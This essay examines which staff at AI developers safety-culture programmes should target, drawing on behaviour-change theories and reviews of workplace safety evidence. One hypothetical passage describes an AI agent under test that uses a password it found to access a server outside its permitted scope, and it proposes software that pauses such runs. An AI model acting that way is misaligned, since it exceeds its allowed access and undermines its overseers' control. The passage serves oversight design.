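# Which staff at AI developers should safety-culture programmes target, and do such programmes work?

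## What is safety culture at an AI developer, and who shapes it?

Safety culture is the shared values and habits that show how much weight an organisation gives safety relative to other goals, such as speed, cost or being first. The idea spread after the 1986 Chernobyl reactor disaster, when the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations agency for nuclear technology, and other bodies named poor safety culture among the main causes. *Measuring and Promoting Safety Culture*, Washburn's literature review for the US National Safety Council, traces the surge of research on the subject to that accident. Regulators and researchers have since applied the idea to aviation, railways and hospitals, and recently to AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and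 colleagues, 2024) suggests that such a company might have to show a regulator evidence of its safety culture, or score well enough in an independent assessment, as part of its case that a high-risk system is safe.

A safety-culture programme is a planned effort to change that culture, for instance through a training course, coaching for managers or a new way to report faults. Its designers must choose which staff to target. A large AI developer may employ thousands of people, and only a few of them decide whether to release a new model.

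### Culture and climate

Researchers have never agreed on a definition of safety culture. *Issues and complexities in safety culture assessment in healthcare* counts more than 51 proposed definitions. Most of them share a core. In the National Academies' 2024 report on US aviation safety, *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation*, an expert committee treats safety culture as the priority an organisation assigns to safety, and uses the organisational theorist Edgar Schein's three levels of culture. The surface level is what a visitor can observe, such as how people talk and what they are rewarded or punished for. The middle level is the values the organisation professes in mission statements and written policies. The bottom level is assumptions so familiar that hardly anyone voices them. An AI developer's published safety policy belongs to the middle level. If its engineers take for granted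 that the launch date will hold whatever the testers find, that assumption belongs to the bottom level, and reading the policy won't reveal it.

Safety climate is narrower than safety culture. It is what staff say, usually in a survey, about how much priority their workplace currently gives safety. Griffin and Curcuruto (2016), in *Safety Climate in Organizations*, stress that climate belongs to a group, so one engineer's view that her managers cut corners counts as climate only if her colleagues share it. Climate also changes faster than culture. Washburn's example is a company that falls behind schedule and asks staff to skip maintenance. A survey during the rush would look worse than one from a quiet month, even though the underlying culture was the same.

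Most studies measure climate, largely for practical reasons. Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2018) note that researchers study culture by observing and interviewing people, and climate by handing out a questionnaire. Wasil and colleagues report that a thorough assessment in nuclear power involves teams of international experts who visit the site, watch operating procedures, read documents, interview and survey staff, and review the organisation's record of decisions. This is slow and expensive, and Washburn adds that interview findings are hard to compare between sites. A climate questionnaire can have as few as six items, and researchers can compare its scores before and after a programme.

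Survey scores leave out much of safety culture. *The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire*, a paper on a survey for hospital staff, uses the word "climate" for questionnaire results because surveys generally cannot capture the behaviour, values and competencies that are also part of culture. But Griffin and Curcuruto point to numerous studies of "safety culture" that measure only climate. So a claim that a programme improved safety culture usually means that staff gave more favourable survey answers. Surveys also miss the staff who don't respond. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, surveyed its own safety office in 2023, 37% replied, compared with the 70% or more that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gets in its surveys. The people who skip such surveys may well be the ones least inclined to speak up.

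### Ten traits of a healthy safety culture

Regulators in several industries have used the IAEA's *A Harmonized Safety Culture Model* (2020) as a fuller account of what to look for. This working document, which is not an official publication, merges several overlapping lists from nuclear operators and regulators into ten traits: individual responsibility, a questioning attitude, communication, leader responsibility, decision-making, a respectful work environment, continuous learning, problem identification and resolution, raising concerns, and work planning.

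The IAEA lists more concrete attributes under each trait, and some of them apply readily to AI. A questioning attitude includes stopping when uncertain and asking for advice. A researcher who saw a model score suspiciously low on a test for dangerous abilities would check whether the test had worked before reporting the result. Decision-making includes establishing that an action is safe before proceeding, rather than carrying on until someone proves it unsafe. For a developer, that would mean putting the burden of proof on the team that wants to release a model. Raising concerns calls for at least one confidential channel outside the influence of line management, so that an engineer whose research lead has dismissed a failed test can go to someone who does not answer to that lead. Leader responsibility covers promotions and budgets as well as what leaders say, and staff would learn a good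 deal from whether a colleague who delayed a launch for more testing was promoted the next year.

The IAEA does not intend the model as a checklist and advises each industry to adapt it. The research behind the traits is also uneven. In *A Targeted Review of Safety Culture Interventions*, conducted for the FAA, Beckel, Yetter and Worthington (2026) looked for programmes under each of the ten traits and found none for questioning attitude or decision-making. They may have missed some, because they relied only on suggestions from experts and a targeted search of Google Scholar. Still, these two traits bear most directly on whether a company releases an AI model it has doubts about.

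### Who can decide, stop or report

The best public evidence on formal powers comes from developers' safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage catastrophic risks. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared the frameworks of five Western developers as they stood in November 2025. Developers revise these documents, and the written rules may not match what happens in practice.

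The board is at the top of the company and can typically replace the chief executive. At some developers, it also had a formal role in safety decisions. OpenAI's board had a Safety and Security Committee that could reverse management decisions. At Anthropic, decisions on whether to go ahead with a model went to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees. However, directors depend heavily on what executives choose to tell them.

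Executives make most of the large choices: whether to train, pause or release a model, and how much money and computing power safety work gets. At Anthropic, the chief executive decided together with a Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the company's safety policy. OpenAI's leadership could accept or reject the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group. Meta's framework left the decision to a "leadership team" without listing its members, and xAI's did not define how the company reached deployment decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that across twelve developers it was unclear who held the final decision or a veto, and that most companies used noncommittal phrases such as "may consider" when they wrote about steps as serious as pausing development. A programme for these decision-makers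 would therefore first have to identify them.

Safety staff test models, study how they might cause harm and advise on safeguards. They can usually only recommend. OpenAI's advisory group reviewed the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards, but leadership could overrule it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer had a share in the decision itself. Companies' frameworks rarely provide for such a post. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on having a dedicated executive risk officer, and the median score was zero. Seven of the twelve also scored zero on internal audit, the function that checks on the board's behalf whether a company follows its own procedures.

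Line managers direct a team's daily work, and at an AI developer they are mostly research and engineering leads. They can give a test another week, halt an experiment that behaves oddly, and decide whether to pass on a junior colleague's concern, though they can rarely block a release. According to Washburn, supervisors in other industries who show real concern for safety influence how closely their teams follow the rules.

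Other staff have less formal power but see more of the work. Engineers and researchers, who write the code, prepare the training data and run the experiments, can stop their own task and report anything that looks wrong. Non-technical staff in sales, law, recruitment or communications can also report problems, and their own work can affect safety. For example, a salesperson who promises a customer a delivery date puts pressure on the testers, perhaps without knowing it. How safely staff could report problems differed between companies. Anthropic had anonymous channels to the Responsible Scaling Officer and the board, and OpenAI had a policy for tracking and investigating each report. Future of Life Institute found no mention of internal reporting or protection against retaliation in the frameworks of Google DeepMind and Meta, though those companies may have such rules elsewhere. Staff can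 also resign or protest together, which is sometimes their strongest way to influence the company.

### Why "everyone or a few?" may have two answers

These groups do two rather different kinds of thing. Everyday safety behaviour means the safety-relevant things that many employees do. For example, an engineer might notice and report, before a launch, that a software bug has dropped a tenth of the questions from a safety test. A high-level safety decision is a choice that a few people make, such as whether to release a model when the company's own advisers think the safeguards are too weak.

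Programmes meant to change everyday behaviour need to reach many staff, because anyone's work can contain bugs and a course that misses half the engineers won't improve the work they do. But such programmes may not need to reach everyone. If five people review the same test results, one alert reviewer can be enough to catch a problem, whereas if one person handles a step alone, nobody else is there to catch a lapse.

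The number of staff a programme reaches matters much less for high-level decisions. A course for two thousand engineers changes a release decision only if it changes what the few people making that decision know, want or fear. This can happen, since executives rely on information from staff and may worry about losing them. Executives also affect engineers' everyday decisions, since the release schedule they set determines whether an engineer has time to investigate a bug. The distinction between high-level and everyday decisions is therefore a rough one, and some decisions fall in between, such as a research lead's choice to continue a troubling experiment.

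The corporate governance of AI developers, meaning the rules and roles by which a company directs itself and holds its leaders to account, has two open research problems that match this distinction. The first is risk awareness, or how to give the entire workforce the knowledge, tools and responsibility to manage risk. Banks train all employees to recognise money laundering and caterers have to train staff in food safety, but the severe risks from AI are less certain and harder to picture, so it is not obvious what a course should teach. There is also no good public measure of how aware of risk staff at the leading developers are now. The second problem is competence and accountability at the top, which includes what technical expertise senior managers and directors need, which of them is responsible for which risk, and who answers for the harm if a risk goes unmanaged.

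### Kinds of programme, and what counts as success

Training is the most familiar kind of programme. In coaching with feedback, an observer watches how managers or workers act, tells them what they did, and returns later to check whether their behaviour has changed. In leadership visits, senior managers go where the work happens to ask about hazards and act on the answers. At an AI developer, an executive might sit in on the meeting where testers review their results. In staff-led projects, employees pick a problem and work out the remedy themselves. Reporting systems let people report faults and near misses, and Washburn notes that people use them less when they expect management to do nothing. Across industries, programmes most often use planned conversations about safety, and nearly half of the documented programmes include leadership training for managers.

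Any of these can succeed in one sense and fail in another, so it helps to rank the possible outcomes in five levels. The lowest is knowledge, such as how to report a fault. The second is attitudes, such as the belief that reporting is worth the trouble. The third is climate scores, which measure how far staff as a group say their managers take safety seriously. The fourth is behaviour that someone other than the employee can check, such as the number of faults people report or the share of tests they complete before a launch. The highest is accidents and the harm they do.

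Improvement on one measure, such as knowledge or survey answers, does not prove improvement on another, such as behaviour. Staff may know a procedure but skip it under a deadline, or give the survey answers they think their employer wants. Washburn reports no strong link between how dangerous workers think their job is and how safely they behave, so persuading staff that AI is risky may not be enough to change their behaviour. Large reviews covering tens of thousands of workers do find that better safety climate goes with safer behaviour and fewer incidents. But a well-run company may have both for some other reason, and a recent accident can itself worsen the climate. Washburn cites a count of only about twenty studies that had tested a programme in a workplace. Nearly all of them reported better safety culture, but most such work in fact targets climate, so much of the reported improvement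 is probably in climate.

Whether researchers can tell that the programme caused a change depends on the comparison they make. In a randomised trial, they assign people or groups to a programme by chance, so they can credit later differences to it. In one trial that Washburn describes, researchers randomly assigned health-care managers to a workshop on safety leadership, a workshop on general leadership, or no workshop. In a quasi-experiment, researchers compare groups with and without a programme but do not assign them by chance, so the groups may have differed from the start.

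The strongest evidence that a safety-culture programme works is hard to get at an AI developer. The gravest harms that developers plan for are rare or have not yet happened, and counts of smaller incidents may rise after a good programme because people have started to report them. High-level decisions are also hard to study because a company makes few major releases in a year and the same few people decide on them, so there is little to randomise or count. Evidence about those decisions would have to come from something closer to the nuclear inspectors' method of reviewing records of what the decision-makers knew, what advice they had, and what they did with it.

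## What do theories of change say about whom to target?

Every safety-culture programme rests on some idea of why staff act as they do. A course may help engineers who skip a check because they don't know how to run it. It probably won't help if they skip the check because their research lead praises whoever finishes first, in which case someone should talk to the lead. Psychologists and management scholars have developed such ideas into theories. Psychologists mostly start with the individual and ask what has to be in place before she acts, while management scholars mostly start with the company and ask what its leaders have to do.

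### Capability, opportunity and motivation

COM-B is a psychological theory that a behaviour (B) happens only if a person has the capability (C), opportunity (O) and motivation (M) for it. Michie, van Stralen and West (2011) proposed it in *The behaviour change wheel* after reviewing nineteen frameworks for classifying behaviour-change programmes, none of which covered every kind of programme. They took the three conditions from a 1991 meeting of behavioural theorists and from American criminal law, under which a prosecutor has to show that the accused had the means, the opportunity and a motive.

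Capability is a person's physical and psychological capacity to perform the behaviour, including the necessary knowledge and skill. Opportunity is everything outside the person that makes the behaviour possible or prompts it, including physical factors such as time and social ones such as what the people around them treat as thinkable. Motivation includes habits, emotions and impulses as well as deliberate plans and judgements. Michie and colleagues regard all of these as necessary except deliberate motivation, presumably because people do a great deal without deciding to. *Ethical preparedness in health research and care* explains that, under this model, a person, group or organisation must also want to perform the behaviour more than they want to do something else. For example, an engineer may sincerely want to look into an odd test result but want even more to finish before the weekend.

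Michie and colleagues separate education, which imparts knowledge, from training, which builds skill. Both can raise capability, and better understanding can also change what people think is worth doing. Opportunity, however, depends on the environment. COM-B therefore predicts that a course will work where staff lack knowledge, skill or a good reason to act, and disappoint where they lack time, tools or permission. Under this theory, a programme should target whoever can supply the missing condition, whatever their rank, and that may not be the person whose behaviour has to change.

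It can also be hard to see which condition is missing. Michie and colleagues discuss a study of family doctors who were supposed to advise smokers to quit. One variable, how much the doctors worried about harming the relationship with the patient, explained differences in how often they gave the advice. A programme to calm that worry would leave other barriers in place, because the doctors as a group also had little time, no prompt to raise the subject and no reward for doing so. A barrier that every doctor faces cannot explain differences between doctors, so it does not show up in the statistics even if it matters most. Similarly, a survey at an AI developer that compared engineers who report faults with engineers who don't would miss any obstacle that all of them share, such as a release schedule with no slack.

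In the framework's modest original tests, two of its designers independently sorted the parts of England's 2010 tobacco strategy into their categories and agreed 88% of the time. They agreed 79% of the time on official obesity guidance. So people can apply the categories fairly consistently, but Michie and colleagues left it to future research to test whether programmes designed this way work better. COM-B is also so broad that it can explain almost any failure afterwards, since some condition will always turn out to have been missing. This makes it more useful as a checklist before a programme starts than as a theory to test in a trial.

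### From attitudes to intentions to action

*Theory of planned behavior* (Ajzen, 1991) argues that people mostly do what they intend to do, provided the act is under their control. Three things shape their intention: their attitude to the act (how good or bad an idea they think it is), the subjective norm (the social pressure they perceive to do it or not), and perceived behavioural control (how easy or hard they expect it to be). Perceived control also affects whether they persist. In Ajzen's example, two people want equally badly to learn to ski, and the one who is confident of succeeding is more likely to keep at it.

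Ajzen insists that researchers ask about the exact behaviour they want to predict, in the setting where it will happen. To predict donations to the Red Cross, they should ask about giving money to the Red Cross rather than about generosity. By the same logic, a survey finding that engineers care about AI safety is weak evidence of whether they would halt a test run the evening before a deadline. Decent evidence supports this point. *Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions* (Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa, 2024) cites a review from the late 1970s of 54 studies on general attitudes and behaviour, 25 of which found no significant relation between the two. Programmes that target attitudes to a specific act also do better than those that target general attitudes.

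This theory supports training somewhat more than COM-B does. A good course could improve all three sources of intention by explaining why halting a run is sensible, letting engineers hear that their colleagues agree, and giving them enough practice to feel able to do it. Training alone should therefore work when people actually control the act. But Ajzen lists time, money, skills and the cooperation of others among the requirements for control, and a course supplies only the skills. If an engineer finishes the course more determined to halt unsafe runs, but only her research lead has the authority to do so, her behaviour will stay the same.

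How much control people feel they have also affects which message is worth sending. La Barbera and Ajzen (2021) found that when people felt they had little control over an act, their intentions depended less on their own attitude and more on perceived social pressure. If that carries over to workplaces, arguments for reporting would have the least effect on junior staff who feel powerless, and the visible expectations of their colleagues and manager would influence them more.

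The theory has two well-known weaknesses. First, Michie and colleagues object that it leaves out habit, impulse, self-control and emotion. An engineer who clicks past her fortieth warning of the day is probably not weighing up attitudes and norms. Second, Hagger (2025), in *Psychological Determinants of Health Behavior*, notes that most studies in this field show only correlations, though researchers often write as if they had found causes. People who report faults may think well of reporting because they are used to it, in which case a course that improved everyone's opinion of reporting would produce few extra reports.

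### How much can training do by itself?

Experiments on behaviour change give a rough answer. Albarracín and colleagues collected meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, and ranked programmes by what they tried to change. Among programmes aimed at individuals, those that taught facts had the smallest effect. The other targets, from smallest effect to largest, were general skills such as self-control, general attitudes, beliefs, emotions, skills for the specific behaviour, attitudes to the specific behaviour, and habits.

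Teaching people facts barely changed their behaviour. Educational programmes on climate change shifted behaviour by 0.09 of a standard deviation, which is too small to notice without statistics. Giving people information about vaccines raised their odds of getting vaccinated by about 4%, and correcting misinformation did not raise them at all. People who know more about finance manage their money more sensibly, with a correlation of 0.29, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the correlation fell to 0.09 when researchers measured knowledge first and behaviour later, so much of the original link probably came from people learning about money by handling it.

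Training can fall at either end of this ranking, depending on what participants do. A lecture on catastrophic risk followed by a quiz is meant to increase knowledge. A session in which engineers rehearse stopping a misbehaving system, get feedback and try again is meant to build a specific skill, which ranks well above knowledge. If engineers repeat the drill until stopping the system becomes automatic for them, it starts to build a habit.

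Albarracín and colleagues also ranked programmes that change people's circumstances. Legal and administrative sanctions were the weakest. Showing people what others do worked better than telling them what others approve of. Material incentives and social support were stronger still, and access, meaning resources or default settings that make the behaviour easier, was the strongest. Managers control several of these. A research lead can support an engineer when she raises a doubt, and an executive can pay for spare computing time so that a cancelled test sets the team back less. Albarracin (2025), in *Scientific Impact on Socially Beneficial Behaviors*, reports a similar order, but it reuses the effect sizes from the 2024 review, so it isn't independent confirmation.

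It is unclear how much of this applies to staff at a technology company. Much of the research is about health and the environment, and usually studies members of the public with no boss watching them. Vaccination may also be easier or harder to change than saving energy, so two kinds of programme may get different results partly because researchers tested them on different behaviours. I trust the bottom of the ranking more than the exact order above it, because giving people facts alone did badly across several quite different behaviours.

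Programme designers nevertheless often target knowledge. *A systematic review of hand hygiene improvement strategies* examined 41 studies of attempts to get hospital staff to clean their hands. Of these, 29 targeted knowledge, only 11 targeted social influence, and none addressed how to maintain the new behaviour. Five studies worked mainly on winning senior management's support, which the reviewers could not fit into their classification because it did not directly target hand-washing. A theory of individual behaviour can easily leave out executives in this way, even where their support decides whether a programme goes ahead.

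### Three theories of organisational change

In 1947, the psychologist Kurt Lewin described change as three steps: unfreeze a group's present habits, move the group to new ones, and freeze those in place. He saw a habit as a balance between forces that push for change and forces that hold it back. Leaders can push harder, but removing an obstacle creates less tension. Lewin targeted the working group because someone who departs from the group's standard alone tends to drift back to it. On this view, a developer should train an evaluation team together and have it agree on new rules, rather than send its members one by one to a company-wide course.

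Lewin's best-known evidence comes from wartime experiments in which American housewives either heard a lecture on cooking unpopular cuts of meat or discussed the idea as a group. Far more of the women in the discussion groups later served the meat. But those women had also raised their hands to show they were willing to try it, so the discussion may have mattered less than the public promise. The experiments support working with groups over lecturing them. They don't test the three-step sequence, which Lewin discussed only briefly and later management writers turned into a general method.

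John Kotter of Harvard Business School starts higher up in the organisation. His eight steps, set out in a 1995 article and the 1996 book *Leading Change*, are to create a sense of urgency, form a guiding coalition, develop a vision, communicate it, remove obstacles, secure early successes, build on them, and anchor the new ways in the company's culture. The coalition needs enough rank, expertise and credibility to carry the change through. Kotter suggested that three to five people might be enough in the first year, but that a large company would later need 20 to 50. He also suggested that about three-quarters of managers had to be convinced that business as usual was unacceptable. Staff training comes in the middle of this sequence, after the coalition has formed, and Kotter would expect little from a course that came first.

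Those figures are Kotter's impressions from watching more than a hundred companies try to remake themselves. He had no comparison group, and he judged which steps mattered after he knew how each company had fared. Firms that were going to do well anyway may have found it easier to form coalitions and celebrate early successes. Many of the companies were also trying to become more competitive, a goal the chief executive and shareholders shared. A safety programme may require a company to launch later than its rivals, and a coalition for that could be much harder to form.

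Edgar Schein's theory implies that safety-culture programmes should target leaders' own routines. He thought staff learn a company's real priorities from what its leaders regularly ask about and measure, how they react in a crisis, where they spend money, and whom they promote or dismiss. Mission statements and formal procedures can reinforce those signals but cannot outweigh them. If an AI developer's chief executive asks about the launch date every week and about test failures once a quarter, Schein would expect staff to conclude that the launch date matters more, whatever their safety course taught.

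Schein based his account largely on long consulting work inside companies, which can uncover assumptions that questionnaires would miss but can't separate a leader's influence from other influences in the firm. Even so, his claim is easier to test than Kotter's sequence. Researchers could change what some managers measure and reward, leave other managers alone, and compare how the two groups' teams behave.

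### Who needs to do what differently?

Nobody can use these theories to choose whom to target without first naming the behaviour that should change, and "improve safety culture" is too vague. Applied behaviour scientists therefore like to begin by asking who needs to do what differently. They then use interviews, surveys and observation to find out what stands in the way, choose a remedy that fits the obstacle and is within their power, and try it on a small scale before spreading it.

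Suppose, for example, that a non-profit wants development teams at mid-sized AI firms to keep audit trails. An audit trail is a record of how a company built an AI system, such as where the training data came from and what risks the team considered, kept so that an outside auditor can check it. The "who" is the development team, and the "what" is documenting its work as it goes along. In interviews, the teams say they know about audit trails from other industries but have never kept one. Some like the idea because a reputation for responsible work would help them recruit. Others worry that detailed records would expose customers' data and break privacy law. Releases also come so fast that the teams can barely keep their internal documentation up to date.

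An online seminar on how to keep an audit trail would address inexperience, but not the privacy worry or the shortage of time. The privacy worry calls for legal advice or a record format that leaves out customer data. The shortage of time calls for dedicated staff, or a rule that a project can't pass its next milestone until a senior manager has signed off the records. The non-profit can't impose such a rule or fine anyone. It could award a prize for the best audit trail, though that may not influence firms with no hope of winning. So after asking what development teams need to do differently and what stops them, the non-profit has to ask the same about the managers who set their schedules.

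The interviews in this example are imaginary, so the example illustrates the method but is not evidence that it works. The method looks for influences that many people share, so it best suits large groups, such as the teams at dozens or hundreds of firms. It suits release decisions less well because very few people make them.

### An engineer sees an agent leave its permitted scope

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at a large AI developer is testing an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. The agent is permitted to use only a few isolated machines. Halfway through the run, the engineer sees in the logs that the agent has found a password and used it to access another team's server. Nothing seems damaged. The research lead needs the results by evening, and a restart would take until the next morning. The engineer has to decide whether to stop the run and whether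 to report what happened.

Stopping the run and reporting the problem are two behaviours with different obstacles. Stopping the run delays the team by a day. Reporting takes ten minutes, but it may embarrass the lead or start an investigation. An engineer might well stop the run, quietly fix the permissions and start again without reporting anything, and the company would then never learn that its agent uses passwords it comes across.

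Training can remove several of the obstacles. The engineer may not know where the permitted scope ends, or may mistake the stray login for a logging fault. She may not know how to stop the agent without losing the record of what it did, or who should receive the report. A course could cover all of this, and practice on staged incidents would also make her more confident, which is important in its own right in Ajzen's theory. A course could also change her attitude by explaining that a harmless breach in a test can be an early sign of how the system would behave with real access.

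Her research lead controls other obstacles. If engineers need the lead's approval to stop a run, and the lead is in a meeting, training won't help. The lead can give the whole team standing permission to stop any run that leaves its scope. Lewin would have the team discuss and adopt this rule together, so that an engineer who stops a run is following the group's standard rather than defying it. The lead's reaction to false alarms also affects whether engineers stop runs. If a colleague stopped a run last month over what turned out to be nothing, and the lead sighed and asked him to be more careful next time, the whole team has learnt not to stop runs.

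The lead may be under pressure too. If executives have promised customers the model by Thursday and judge research leads on meeting such dates, a day's delay counts against the lead. Executives can move the date, provide enough computing power for a second run, and stop penalising the team for justified delays. They can also set up a reporting channel that bypasses the lead. Someone at the top still has to act on the report, and a course for engineers can't ensure that.

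The company could also use a remedy that barely involves culture: software that automatically pauses the run whenever the agent connects to a machine outside its scope. Michie and colleagues would call this environmental restructuring, and their example is an on-screen prompt that reminds doctors to ask about smoking. The engineer would no longer have to decide whether to stop the run, but somebody would still have to decide whether to resume it and whether to report what happened. An executive would also have to fund the software, and the lead would have to refrain from asking the team to switch it off when it becomes annoying.

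### Where the theories disagree

The theories overlap a good deal. Kotter's removal of obstacles resembles opportunity in COM-B, and both Ajzen and Lewin treat social pressure as important. Only Kotter gives figures, and rough ones, for what share of a workforce has to change before the rest follow, a question that threshold models address. But the theories differ on whom to approach first and on what training achieves alone, and trials in other industries can test some of these claims.

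| Theory | Whom to target first | What training alone should do | A finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| COM-B | Whoever can supply the missing capability, opportunity or motivation | Work if staff lack knowledge, skill or a reason to act; fail if they lack time, tools or permission | Training changes behaviour even where staff still have no time or authority to act |
| Theory of planned behaviour | Each person who has to act | Work if it strengthens intentions and staff control the act | Intentions rise, staff have full control, and behaviour stays the same |
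| Lewin's three steps | The whole working group | Fade if people train singly and return to an unchanged group | People trained singly change as much, and for as long, as teams trained together |
| Kotter's eight steps | A senior coalition, then most managers | Achieve little without urgency and senior backing | A staff course produces lasting change with no senior support |
| Schein's account of leadership | Leaders who decide what the company measures and rewards | Achieve little if leaders go on rewarding something else | Leaders change what they measure and reward, and staff carry on as before |

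## Does training the whole workforce change behaviour?

A course is the easiest safety programme to give to everyone, because once an AI developer has made an online module on reporting faults, it can send it to five thousand employees almost as cheaply as to fifty. Much of the best evidence on whether courses change behaviour comes from farms, hospitals, factories and building sites, where researchers can count injuries. Courses alone have achieved little there. The results from studies of hospital staff are more encouraging, but those studies mostly measured what staff said in surveys.

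### A hundred studies of accidents at work

*Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 100 studies, selected from almost 43,000 records, that tested 120 programmes to prevent accidents in any industry. Most of the studies counted injuries, and most of the others counted hazards or unsafe acts. The searches ended in July 2015, so the review misses newer studies.

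Only 20 of the 120 programmes had gone through a randomised trial. For another 43, researchers compared the changes at workplaces with and without the programme. For the remaining 57, they took repeated measurements, often over several years, which suits laws and new machinery that reach everybody at once. Dyreborg and colleagues excluded more than 80 studies that only compared one group before and after a programme, a weak design because injuries can fall for many other reasons.

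The review graded the evidence for each kind of programme by how many good studies agreed. Strong evidence meant at least three high-quality studies with consistent findings. Moderate evidence meant two high-quality studies or three of at least medium quality, and limited evidence meant one high-quality study or two of at least medium quality. A high-quality study had to meet eight of ten or eleven criteria, such as a clear reason why the programme should work and proof that the workplace had carried it out. Just under a third of the programmes had a high-quality study.

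These grades describe how much good evidence there is, not how large the effect is. For example, there is strong evidence that enforcing safety laws has a small effect in the long run. Several kinds of training are graded "limited evidence for no effect", which means only that a few decent studies tested for an effect and found none.

### Lectures, videos and coaching

Most of the review's results are odds ratios, which compare the odds of an injury with and without the programme. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 0.5 means the programme halved the odds. Each ratio comes with a range of values that fit the data reasonably well. If the range includes 1, the programme may have had no effect.

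Three studies of teaching gave a combined odds ratio of 0.90, with a range of 0.56 to 1.46, so the teaching could have been quite useful or even harmful. Student nurses in China had an hour's lecture and a 20-minute video on avoiding needle injuries, health workers in Iran had lessons on the same subject, and commercial motorcyclists in Nigeria had lectures and discussions on safe riding. Two other studies tracked injuries for longer. In one, a single session with a 14-minute video on the main causes of death in logging made no detectable difference over eight years. In the other, training on a large Italian construction project had at most a very small effect, but only 29% of the workforce took part, so the result is weak evidence about training everyone.

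A randomised trial with about 4,000 US postal workers is more informative. Researchers gave some of them classes, safety training and individual coaching to prevent back injuries. The odds ratio for injury was 1.11 (0.90 to 1.37), so the programme is unlikely to have cut the odds by more than a tenth. However, Dyreborg and colleagues think it probably made people report more injuries, which could have hidden a benefit.

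Adding more measures aimed at individuals did not obviously help. In a trial on 316 Iowa farms, a package of safety reviews, health checks, education and payments for taking part gave an odds ratio of 0.99 (0.63 to 1.56) after three years.

Laws that require a whole industry to train its workers allow training to be tested on a larger scale. After US regulators required training in surface mines, permanently disabling injuries fell, but other injuries did not follow the same pattern, so Dyreborg and colleagues did not attribute the fall to the rule. A law that required safety education for young tractor drivers also had no clear effect on their road accidents. By contrast, the odds of a needle injury in US health care fell by about a third after a law required safer devices.

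### Equipment did better than instruction

The most effective programmes in the review were engineering controls, which remove a hazard or put a barrier between it and the worker. Two studies of logging companies in West Virginia illustrate the difference. A programme that gave company representatives eight hours of training, followed by site visits and incentives, had an odds ratio of 1.00 (0.44 to 2.27). Companies that replaced some of their chainsaw work with tree-cutting machines had an odds ratio of 0.27 (0.14 to 0.52) compared with the rest of the industry. Firms that can afford such machines may be safer in other ways, but that probably doesn't explain a gap this large.

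When hospitals brought in safer needle devices and took the old ones away, needle injuries fell by half in one study and by four-fifths in another. At a Texas hospital where staff could still get the old devices, injuries fell by only about a fifth. Across the controlled studies, equipment that worked without any decision by staff cut the odds of harm by about two-thirds.

These findings warrant some caution. Few of the engineering studies were randomised, and one randomised hospital trial that tested both safer needles and a one-hour group session did not establish an effect of either. The review is also inconsistent about the size of the effect in the first year, rating it strong in one place and moderate in another. The engineering studies usually dealt with one hazard, whereas many courses tried to prevent every kind of injury, so some of the gap may come from the courses' vague aims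 rather than from the limits of training itself.

Dyreborg and colleagues conclude, from what they call strong evidence, that programmes for groups or organisations work better than programmes for individuals. But much of the advantage comes from equipment. Setting safety targets for whole groups and giving them feedback had no demonstrable effect within a year. Advice from safety consultants also had no demonstrable effect, and inspections cut the odds of injury by only about 5%. Coaching supervisors had little to moderate effect, though the evidence was limited. Programmes that acted on several levels at once often did better, especially if they included engineering. No studies of attempts to change safety culture in the deeper sense met the review's inclusion criteria. The review is therefore good reason to doubt that lectures work, but there is less reason to expect a programme to work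 just because it addresses groups.

At an AI developer, the closest equivalent to a safer needle is probably the software that automatically pauses a run. The Texas result suggests that this software would help less if engineers could easily work without it.

### Four programmes in one company

It is hard to compare kinds of training when one study concerns loggers and another nurses. Gregersen and colleagues avoided this problem by trying four programmes with drivers at a single Swedish telecommunications company and comparing road accidents in each group with those in a control group.

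| Programme | What it involved | Odds ratio for accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign | Meetings with talks, films and leaflets on seasonal hazards and company-specific problems | 1.39 (0.96 to 2.01) |
| Driver training | Nearly eight hours of practice in manoeuvring, handling skids and commenting aloud while driving | 0.60 (0.43 to 0.83) |
| Group discussion | Three one-hour meetings of 8 to 15 drivers about road-safety problems and what to do about them | 0.53 (0.36 to 0.77) |
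| Group bonus | Money for a shared treat, reduced after each accident that a member of the group caused | 0.72 (0.53 to 0.96) |

The campaign gave drivers relevant information face to face, but their accidents did not fall. Practice worked much better, which fits Albarracín and colleagues' finding that programmes that build a specific skill change behaviour more than programmes that teach facts.

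The discussions did at least as well as the practice in less than half the time. Gregersen took the idea from Kurt Lewin's work on changing habits in groups, and drivers from the same unit led the meetings. But the company had also agreed to follow up the drivers' suggestions, so safer conditions, such as better routes or schedules, may have contributed to the result. Dyreborg and colleagues could not tell how much. They nonetheless classed the discussions as a programme to change individual attitudes, which shows how blurred the line between individual and group programmes can be.

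Other studies of discussion and counselling had mixed results. When farm families received visits and detailed advice on which tasks were safe for children, their children had about half the odds of injury over nearly three years. Two programmes with shorter follow-up, one for hospital staff and one that encouraged workers to wear protective glasses, had no clear effect.

Reporting is a problem here too. The discussions may have changed which accidents drivers reported, and the bonus gave everyone in the group a reason not to report a minor collision. An AI developer that paid teams for having few incidents would give them the same reason not to report incidents.

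### Why do the hospital studies look better?

Results were much more hopeful in *Promoting a culture of safety as a patient safety strategy* (Weaver and colleagues, 2013), which reviewed 33 studies of hospital programmes to improve safety culture or climate. Some of these programmes used team training, which teaches staff who treat patients together to communicate better. According to the summary in *Interventions to Increase Patient Safety in Long-Term Care Facilities* (Świtalski, Wnuk and colleagues, 2022), 16 of 20 studies of team training reported a statistically significant improvement in safety culture, as did six of eight studies of comprehensive safety programmes.

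This may not conflict with the accident studies, because all 33 hospital studies relied on staff questionnaires. These measure safety climate, which can improve without any fall in injuries.

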